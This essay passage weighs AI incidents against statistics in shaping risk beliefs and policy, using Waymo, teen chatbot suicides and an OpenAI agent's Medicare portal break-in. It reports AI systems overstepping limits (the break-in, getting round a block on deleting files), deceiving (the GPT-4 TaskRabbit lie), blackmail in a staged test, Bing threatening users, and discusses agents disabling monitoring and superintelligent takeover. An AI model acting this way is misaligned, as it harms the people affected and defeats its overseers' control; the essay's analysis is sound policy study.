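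| Belief before the report | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 30 to 999 | 3% |

Two people can therefore read the same report, both respond correctly, and still disagree.

The result depends heavily on the 2%. If false reports were ten times as common, the ratio would be only 3, and even odds would rise to just 75%, so it matters whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of one divided by the chance of a false alarm. A procedure that gives a false alarm 1% of the time therefore yields a ratio of 100. When ten newspapers repeat one press release, the other nine reports add almost no evidence to the first. A fictional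 scenario has a ratio of 1 however vivid it is, because a novelist can write it whether or not the danger is real.

### Why one case is a poor guide to frequency

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If something goes badly wrong for one user in a million each week, that is about 1,200 cases a week. Newspapers could report a new, real case every day even though each user's weekly risk was one in a million. If the risk were one in a thousand, there would be 1.2 million cases a week, but newspaper coverage might look much the same.

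A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since 1,200 cases a week is more than 60,000 a year. A low rate also means the public may encounter failures that the company's tests missed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. If each of the 1.2 billion users had one conversation a week, the same failure would occur about 120 times a week.

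So how should we weigh one failure against a clean test? Kaur compares two hypotheses about an AI model, one in which it gives harmful answers at some rate and a safer one in which the rate is half as high. The test has 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. Converted from Kaur's units into odds, the results are:

| Harmful answers if the worse hypothesis is true | No harmful answers in the test | One harmful answer in the test |
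|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Favours the safer hypothesis 14 to 1 | Favours the safer hypothesis 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Favours the safer hypothesis 1.3 to 1 | Favours the worse hypothesis 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Favours the safer hypothesis 1.03 to 1 | Favours the worse hypothesis 1.9 to 1 |

In the top row, a single harmful answer suggests that the true rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520. When harm is rare, a clean test provides almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the worse hypothesis. The people most worried about AI are usually worried about rare and extreme failures, and for those it is reasonable to pay more attention to one incident than to a long clean record.

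Unlike the incident databases, some studies record how much AI use they cover. *Wink* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, examined 42,920 real sessions and found some kind of misbehaviour in about 29%. Most of it was mundane, such as ignoring an instruction or failing to use a tool properly. Claude Opus 4.5 strayed from its instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops and failed at using tools more often. So even with good data, whether misbehaviour is becoming more common can depend on which kind someone counts.

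Small counts are a particularly bad guide to trends. Suppose there is one serious break-in this year and three next year. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, at least three of the four would still fall in the second year about 31% of the time.

### What one hot summer shows

Climate scientists have the same problem with single events, and have partly solved it. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, traces the idea of linking single events to emissions back to an article that the Oxford physicist Myles Allen wrote in January 2003, while the flooded Thames was close to his house. A forecaster on the radio had just said that it was impossible to attribute that flood to past emissions, and Allen asked whether it would always be impossible.

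Hot summers happened before humans warmed the planet, so one hot summer is like a single draw from a range of possible summers that has shifted towards heat. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether climate change caused a disaster. Scientists can instead estimate how likely such an event is now (p1) and how likely it would have been without warming (p0). The share of the risk that is due to warming is then:

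1 − p0/p1

If warming raised the yearly chance of an extremely hot summer from 5% to 15%, the share of such summers due to warming would be 1 − 5/15, or two thirds. Over a hundred years in the warmer climate, we would expect 15 of these summers instead of five. Ten of the 15 would be due to warming, though nobody could tell which ten.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* puts the chance that the temperature at Heathrow airport would pass 35 °C at some point in the year at about 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. If warming explains the whole increase, warming since 1975 accounts for about 89% of the 2025 risk, and the planet had already warmed somewhat by 1975. *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) estimates from climate models that warming made heat like that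 of the British heatwaves in those months three to seven times more likely, which means warming accounts for 67% to 86% of the risk.

The share of heat deaths due to warming can vary considerably from month to month. Barnes and colleagues attribute 59% of the heat deaths in May to climate change but only 38% of those in June, when the heat was so extreme that many people would have died even without climate change. These estimates also have wide margins of error, and the Royal Statistical Society notes that news stories often leave them out.

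### Why nobody can do this for an AI incident

Reporters can honestly say how a heatwave relates to the trend, but they can't do this for the Medicare break-in because nobody knows either of the probabilities in the formula.

To estimate p1, the chance of such a break-in today, researchers would need the data on AI use that incident counts lack. It is even less clear what p0 should be. In a world without AI agents, the chance that one breaks into a website is zero, so the formula gives a share of 100%, which is true but useless. Comparing today's models with last year's would show how much of the risk comes from newer models, while comparing them with the same models under stricter controls would show how much comes from weak safeguards. These comparisons are all reasonable but could give very different answers.

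Climate scientists can run a physical model with and without greenhouse gases and check it against decades of weather records. Researchers have no similar model of AI systems, their users and the companies that run them, and developers replace these systems too quickly for a long record to build up.

Researchers could give an older and a newer agent the same task thousands of times. If the older agent broke into a system once per thousand attempts and the newer one three times, two thirds of the newer agent's risk on that task would be due to the change of model. But this would help explain a real incident only if the task resembled what the agent was doing when the incident happened.

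### Signal value

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic argued that people react both to the harm an accident does and to what it suggests about future danger, known as its signal value. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and enormous costs. A train crash that kills many people may cause much less disturbance, because people feel they already understand trains.

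It can be rational for a single incident to change people's beliefs a lot. Suppose some engineers think a new kind of reactor will melt down once in 20,000 years of operation, while others think once in 1,000. A meltdown within the reactors' first 500 combined years of operation is about 16 times as likely if the pessimists are right (39% against 2.5%). If one happens, people who thought both views equally plausible should now be about 94% sure that the pessimists are closer to the truth, even if nobody was hurt. A train crash changes beliefs much less because the rate of train crashes is already well known.

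AI agents are more like a nuclear reactor than a train, so a break-in that exposes no one's records can still be a good reason to worry. But an event's signal value depends on what people think it reveals, and they may be wrong. Slovic listed greater reliance on more expensive energy among the costs of Three Mile Island. People who read too much into an accident may also give up a technology that is safer than its replacement.

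### The cat and the crash rates

Self-driving taxis are the clearest case where an AI incident and a statistic seem to conflict. In late October 2025, a driverless car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a nine-year-old tabby who lived in a corner shop. Waymo, which operated the car, confirmed the death and said the cat had darted underneath as the car pulled away (Mission Local, 2025). KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* reports that witnesses said he had been in front of the car for about seven seconds before that, and that a bystander was crouching beside it to coax him out.

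Neighbours turned a tree into a shrine, and the story reached national newspapers. KQED (2025) reported that Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for a state law that would let counties vote on whether to allow robotaxis.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes causing any injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo calculated these rates itself, but it used crashes that it must report to federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that others can check its calculations.

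The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction is still between about 85% and 99%. A bigger limitation is that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record also can't rule out a rare disaster, such as a faulty software update that makes thousands of cars fail at once.

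The cat incident doesn't contradict Waymo's crash rates, because those rates cover injuries to people and airbag deployments, not cats. KQED says that vehicles hit hundreds of animals in San Francisco each year, but we can't tell whether Waymo's cars hit cats more often than human drivers do without a rate per mile for each.

The death did reveal a specific weakness. Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local's managing editor, told KQED that the cars have no sensors underneath and don't track an animal once it moves out of sight below them. This could matter for people too. The owner of KitKat's shop said of the cat, "That could have been a child in front." In 2023, a driverless car run by another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet.

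A design flaw in one Waymo car is likely to exist in the others, whereas one driver's carelessness is little evidence about other drivers. Copies of an AI model also share its flaws, and millions of people may be using the same model. This is a good reason to take a single AI failure more seriously than a single human failure.

KitKat's death was therefore good evidence that Waymo should improve how its cars detect things underneath them, but poor evidence that the city would be safer without the cars. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone over the same distance. Eskenazi objects that "they're safer than humans" is a simplistic answer, because the company could still do better. He's right that a good average doesn't excuse leaving a known flaw in place. Some people at KitKat's memorial also objected to robotaxis because of lost jobs or because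 nobody had asked the neighbourhood, and crash rates are irrelevant to both complaints.

### Anecdotes and staged tests

Some researchers argue that the evidence for more serious AI dangers consists largely of anecdotes and artificial experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues unintended goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

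Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model that supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal.

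In Bayesian terms, this objection is about the likelihood ratio. If a model that was only following instructions would also have blackmailed the employee, the blackmail is about equally likely whether or not models have harmful aims of their own, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether they do.

One reply is that a staged test can still show what a system is able to do, just as a crash test is informative even though its conditions are artificial. Summerfield and colleagues accept that ability alone creates some risk, but they consider it much less worrying than an inclination to cause harm, because people can tell an obedient system what to do. Their argument is less reassuring when the user is a criminal, who could instruct the system to cause harm.

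A better reply is that similar behaviour has now appeared outside experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of such cases and calls them "real-world proofs of existence". In one, an AI system that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them, against the user's wishes. Users can misdescribe what happened, and a system that is too persistent may appear to be scheming. But together with the Medicare break-in, these reports make it hard to argue that AI systems overstep their limits only in staged tests. They don't show that any system has a hidden long-term goal, or how often such behaviour occurs.

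Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the possible consequences are so bad. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect how likely we think something is, but the stakes should affect what we do about it. A homeowner can insure her house against fire without believing it will probably burn down.

### Threats that feel like threats

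How strongly people react to an incident may have little to do with how much evidence it provides. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006) that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features that global warming lacks. Ethan Zuckerman's notes on one of Gilbert's talks list these as personal, abrupt, immoral and now. By "personal", Gilbert means that someone seems to be behind the threat. He points out that people worry more about anthrax attacks, which kill almost nobody, than about influenza.

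AI incidents seem to fit this description better than climate change does, although some of these classifications are debatable:

| | Gradual warming | A heatwave | The Medicare break-in | KitKat's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | No | No | Yes, an agent and a company | Partly, a company |
| Abrupt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immoral | Not to most people | Not to most people | Yes | Yes |
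| Immediate | Increasingly | Yes | Yes, though disclosed late | Yes |

An AI incident differs from a heatwave mainly because there is someone to blame for it. The British heatwaves of 2026 may have killed as many as 2,700 people, according to Barnes and colleagues, but nobody set out to cause them. Gilbert joked that millions would protest if eating kittens caused climate change, and a company's car killing a cat is a similar case. For most people, the rising line on METR's chart has none of the four features, so in this respect AI trends are no more likely than climate trends to cause public concern.

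Gilbert's idea is plausible, but his essay reports no experiment that tests it. If the four features mattered as much as he suggests, the AI incidents that became public in September 2026 should have changed opinion a lot, but most polls moved by only a few points. Many Americans also worry a great deal about global warming, which supposedly lacks all four.

The features are also a bad guide to which incidents deserve attention. KitKat's death had most of them but was weak evidence about the overall danger to people. If engineers found in a company's records that an agent had tried and failed to disable its own monitoring, the incident would have no victim and might not make the news, but it could be a much better reason to worry.

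## Whether incidents lead to policy

An incident can lead to new rules without changing many people's minds, because a few alarmed ministers may be enough. Most American polls moved by only a few points after the disclosures of September 2026, but Australia's government announced that it would create an AI regulator within two months of learning about the Medicare break-in. The government had already been planning an AI law since July, and the break-in seems to have affected the law's scope more than the decision to have one.

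### Three theories of what follows a shock

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters and industrial accidents change what governments pay attention to. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that worse harm is possible. The harm must also fall on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at the same time, because officials who hear first can prepare an explanation. Birkland found that an event's effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use it. For example, after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil-spill law within 18 months, having failed to agree on one for more than a decade.

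John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why old bills often pass after a disaster. Problems, proposals and political conditions usually develop separately, and a law becomes possible when all three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought most windows close quickly. Advocates therefore keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem is in the news, even if the two are only loosely related.

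In a 1972 essay about environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in which a dramatic event alarms people and makes them confident that someone can fix the problem. They lose interest once they discover what a solution would cost. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm tend to survive after interest fades.

| Theory | Prediction after an AI incident | What would count against it |
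|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Policymakers take up the issue, especially if organised groups push them | A sudden, harmful incident gets no official attention despite active campaigners |
| Policy windows | Governments adopt proposals that already existed | A government designs and passes something entirely new |
| Issue-attention cycle | Support fades once the costs are clear | Attention stays high for years |

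The theories are compatible, so a single case can fit all of them, but they have different practical implications for campaigners. If Kingdon is right, what campaigners do before an incident matters more than what they do after it. If Downs is right, they also have very little time to act afterwards.

### Two deaths and a California law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Three months later Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion chatbots". Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the legislature's final votes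 on SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must regularly remind them that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed because a company broke the law can sue.

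Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant roughly 1.2 million people a week.

Padilla cited the teenagers' deaths to argue for the bill, first Setzer's and later Raine's as well, and Garcia campaigned alongside him. When Newsom signed it, he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by technology. OpenAI's estimate came out after the bill became law, so nobody could have cited it, and the case is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that stories outweigh statistics. Legislators did have other numbers, such as a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, but that figure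 measures use and gives little indication of harm.

OpenAI's estimate would also have been a weak argument for the bill. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a typical year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users would have many conversations about suicide even if it never made anyone worse. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT's replies helped or hurt, and a single estimate can't show a trend. The Raines' complaint quoted the replies and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is true, the company could have noticed that Adam was in danger, which a percentage of all users couldn't show.

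The deaths weren't enough to make every bill law. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if certain harms were foreseeable, and he argued that it could amount to a total ban on children using these tools. The same incidents supported both bills, so they can't explain why only one became law. The content of the proposals must have mattered, as Kingdon would expect.

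Downs's cycle fits less well because almost 20 months passed between Setzer's death and the law, which is a long time for one burst of attention to last. Each lawsuit brought the subject back into the news, and the timing of lawsuits depends little on public interest.

SB 243 will also produce data on trends. From July 2027, companies must report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. Without the stories, the law might not have required companies to count these referrals.

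### The Medicare break-in

The Australian case shows more clearly what an incident changes, because the government published its AI plans shortly before it learned about the break-in.

The OpenAI agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

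| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | by 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The prime minister's office finds out | about 19 September | 9 |

About 90% of the delay came before OpenAI told anyone in government, and the Australian government was responsible for the rest. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real.

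A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay that Albanese complained about. Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If a similar rule had applied to AI companies from the day they learned what their agents had done, the Australian government would have known by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner. But the rule couldn't have shortened the first 54 days of the delay much, because OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing billions of its agents' past test and training runs.

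The government acted quickly once it knew. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. The department's *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing reporting rules, offences and penalties were good enough for cyber incidents involving AI. Within days the government also told departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

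On 10 November Albanese announced the regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies building the most advanced AI would have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place throughout development, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was a possible new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

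Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the break-in, which is at least partly right. But Albanese had already announced an AI plan in July, covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy (SBS News, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call*, 2026). On 26 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, federal and state leaders discussed the coming law. Their communiqué, *Meeting of National Cabinet* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), says the government intended to legislate in early 2027. It goes into detail on worker training and on the energy, water and land that large data centres use. It makes only a general promise to keep Australians safe, and doesn't mention testing advanced models or reporting incidents.

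The timetable for the law was therefore set before the break-in, and duties about dangerous AI behaviour were added afterwards. This is close to what Kingdon describes, except that in his account an existing proposal is put forward as the answer to a new problem, whereas here a planned bill was expanded to deal with one. Some of the new duties might have appeared anyway. The Straits Times reports that the government was already talking more toughly about AI before the news broke. In October several government websites also went offline for urgent repairs, after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

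The break-in may not count as a focusing event under Birkland's strict definition, because officials knew about it several days before the public did. Information Age reports that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. As of early December 2026, Australia has passed no law in response. If Downs is right, ministers will discover the downsides in the months before the vote. One could be a dispute with the Trump administration over rules for American companies.

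### An incident that changed little

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened other users. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it also wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a few turns. The episode was sudden, bizarre and famous, but it is hard to name a law that resulted from it.

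Several explanations are plausible. Nobody was hurt, Microsoft reduced the problem within days, and many people found the chatbot funny. Legislators also had no bill ready that an incident of this kind could have helped pass. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most.

The Bing case is more typical than the other two, since hardly any of the hundreds of AI incidents recorded in 2025 led to a law. Anyone who studies only the incidents that politicians still talk about will greatly overestimate how often incidents change policy.

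### The hope for a warning shot

People who fear a catastrophe from AI often hope that a smaller disaster will come first and shock governments into acting. Such a warning shot would have to come in time, people would have to notice it and draw the right lesson, and a workable policy would have to be ready. If each of these steps had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Even at 90% per step, at least one would fail about a third of the time.

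These figures are invented, but they show why someone can expect plenty of AI incidents and still think it unwise to rely on them.

### Whether one will come in time

The argument against the first step is that the harm a dangerous AI does might not grow in proportion to its abilities. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. A superintelligent AI aiming to take control wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. So any warning has to come from a much weaker system, which may seem harmless.

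The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, The Straits Times carried a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These are real systems overstepping their limits while governments can still respond, though nobody knows how long governments have to do so.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its own agent had done, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email. If OpenAI had not reviewed its old records, or had not disclosed what it found, the incident would not have served as a warning.

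### Whether people will notice

The best-known argument that incidents won't lead to policy is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. Yudkowsky starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

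Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real students, and five of the eight groups failed to report the smoke. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one student in a group would have done so about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm people.

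Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought nothing would do the same for AGI, and that people who waited for such a signal would act too late. Experts might not give a timely warning either. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

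Grace (2021), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Britain that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been reluctant to leave their meals. Some of her other evidence comes from tweets about people ignoring alarms, which are a poor guide to how often this happens because few people tweet about evacuations that go well.

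Grace's more important objection is to the idea that people are paralysed. She accepts that embarrassment makes them react too slowly, but expects concern to grow anyway as evidence builds up and braver people speak first. An alarm can help by giving cautious people something objective to point to, so they don't have to defend their own judgment.

The record since then fits Grace's account better. Americans' worry about jobs and harm from AI rose over several years without any single event that made it respectable. The Medicare break-in also worked as she suggests an alarm can. A prime minister who warned about rogue AI in early 2026 might have sounded as if he were repeating science fiction, but by late September he could describe what had happened to a government website. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that telling a pollster you're worried is very different from acting on it, and that AI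 companies are still building more capable systems.

*The Lemoine Effect* argues instead that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm too early and others correctly dismiss it, making it hard for anyone to raise again, even after the technology has improved. The essay is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the LaMDA chatbot was sentient. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that when AIs "try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news".

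The evidence so far goes against this prediction. Laboratory examples of AIs trying to escape had circulated for years, but the real escapes of 2026 still made news around the world. People in Engagious's focus groups were horrified by the Hugging Face incident, which also suggests that they hadn't grown numb to such stories. People may have grown numb to claims that AI is conscious, which is where the example comes from, and they could grow numb to hacking if break-ins become routine.

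### Whether people will draw the right lesson

Even widely reported incidents can be hard to interpret. One American campaigner for pausing AI development imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. The campaigner thinks it's callous to hope for deaths, and that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. In her view, campaigners therefore have to persuade people just as slowly whether or not a disaster is coming.

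The Medicare break-in didn't cause this confusion because OpenAI said its agent was responsible. A criminal who used AI to attack a hospital would have no reason to admit it. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI was involved.

A near miss is especially ambiguous, because people can conclude either that disaster almost happened or that the safeguards work. Australian ministers expressed both views at one press conference. Albanese said the incident still mattered, although its direct effects were minor, and that the next one could be worse. His deputy, Richard Marles, said Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's cybersecurity.

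*Will there be warning shots?* gives two examples of failing to learn the right lesson from a disaster. COVID-19 killed millions, and experts still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. Even a small chance that it did would seem to justify banning the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 the United States was moving to stop funding such research, but it continued in most of the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove. This was an especially bad case of the process Kingdon's theory describes, because advocates attached a ready-made plan to a disaster it didn't fit.

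Governments usually seem to learn how to prevent a repeat of the same incident. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier. The company shut its pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks, the federal government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. Australia's proposals also include faster reporting and more secure government computers, and measures like these are cheap and hard to oppose.

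Whether this is the right lesson depends on what someone thinks the danger is. Outside evaluation and prompt notification address the danger quite directly if it's companies testing powerful agents carelessly. But if the danger is superintelligence itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a company could obey all these rules and still build it.

Incidents also offer technical lessons, which may be harder to learn. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the design. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI companies can't trace and fix failures this way because they don't understand how their models work inside, so they can only retrain a model until it misbehaves less often.

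### Which conditions mattered

One attempt to predict whether a warning shot will succeed lists eight conditions. The event has to be likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, it has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more, and a response has to be available. None of the commonly discussed disasters clearly meets all eight, according to this analysis. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help, for example, would be visceral but hard to trace to AI, and it might lead governments to spend more on AI for medicine.

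The three incidents in this section have already happened, so the first condition drops out. Rough judgments on the others would be:

| Condition | Teenagers' deaths | Medicare break-in | Bing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Visceral | Very | Barely | Somewhat |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | To most people | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | Disputed in court | Yes, OpenAI admitted it | Yes |
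| Caused a backlash | Against companion chatbots | Against late reporting and weak controls | Briefly |
| Response available | A bill within months of the first lawsuit | A law already planned | No |

The break-in was the least visceral of the three incidents, yet it has prompted the broadest proposals. The Bing incident met most of the conditions, but no response was ready. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on three hand-picked cases, but it fits Kingdon's view that the available policy matters more than the shock. It also counts against the assumption that a warning has to be horrifying to be useful.

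### Whether a policy will be ready

Ministers could add new duties to Australia's planned law, but that doesn't ensure the policy will work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the independent tests and investigations. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralston. Albanese has also withheld the full review, citing security, so outsiders can't easily check whether its recommendations address what went wrong.

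Governments are further from having a policy for the larger danger. An Australian regulator can set conditions for companies that operate in Australia, but the leading AI companies are American and Chinese. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The Straits Times that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". That principle is reasonable for a break-in but offers little help with a system that no court could act against in time. Preventing such a system would probably take an agreement between the countries where companies are building it.

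### Whether politicians need an incident at all

Some people who worry about AI think politicians will act without waiting for a disaster, because their own lives are at stake. They argue that politicians can delay after most accidents because the victims are other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including heads of government. They expect politicians who understand this to treat the risk like a possible war, and compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

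The nuclear example also shows that recognizing a danger can lead governments to build a technology rather than limit it. American leaders took the danger seriously in advance, and they responded by building the bomb before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on terms, and they went on to build tens of thousands of weapons. A politician who believes that AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide that his country has to get it first, and Trump made a similar argument against a slowdown.

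Governments have regulated AI without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. No particular accident prompted California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Schiff and Schiff's experiment with American state legislators is consistent with this, since plain expert information attracted about as much interest as stories did.

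Australia seems to be an intermediate case. Its leaders first planned a law mostly about electricity, water, copyright and jobs, which voters already cared about. They did not add duties aimed at AI systems that act on their own until one of those systems embarrassed them, though it had done very little damage.

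## How to communicate a trend without misleading

Communicators can turn a trend's curve into yes-or-no facts, write a scenario in which the trend causes events, or help people imagine the consequences in their own lives. These are alternatives to the fourth premise, that communicators should lead with incidents. Any of these approaches can mislead people even if every sentence is true, because whether a message misleads depends on how accurate people's beliefs are afterwards.

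### Turning a curve into yes-or-no facts

In the frozen-lake experiment, people rated the impact of climate change somewhat higher when they saw whether the lake froze each winter than when they saw temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog* suggests similar facts that journalists could use, such as whether a town still gets white Christmases.

An AI version could list tasks and show when models became able to do them. The tasks below, and the times they would take a person, are made up, but the horizons in the first row are the METR figures from earlier. "Yes" means the task is shorter than the leading model's 50% horizon.

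| | March 2025 | August 2025 | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours | about 40 hours |
| Fix a bug in a small program (30 minutes) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a tool that merges two customer lists (2 hours) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build a booking page for a clinic (8 hours) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find the security flaws in an online shop (30 hours) | No | No | No | Yes |
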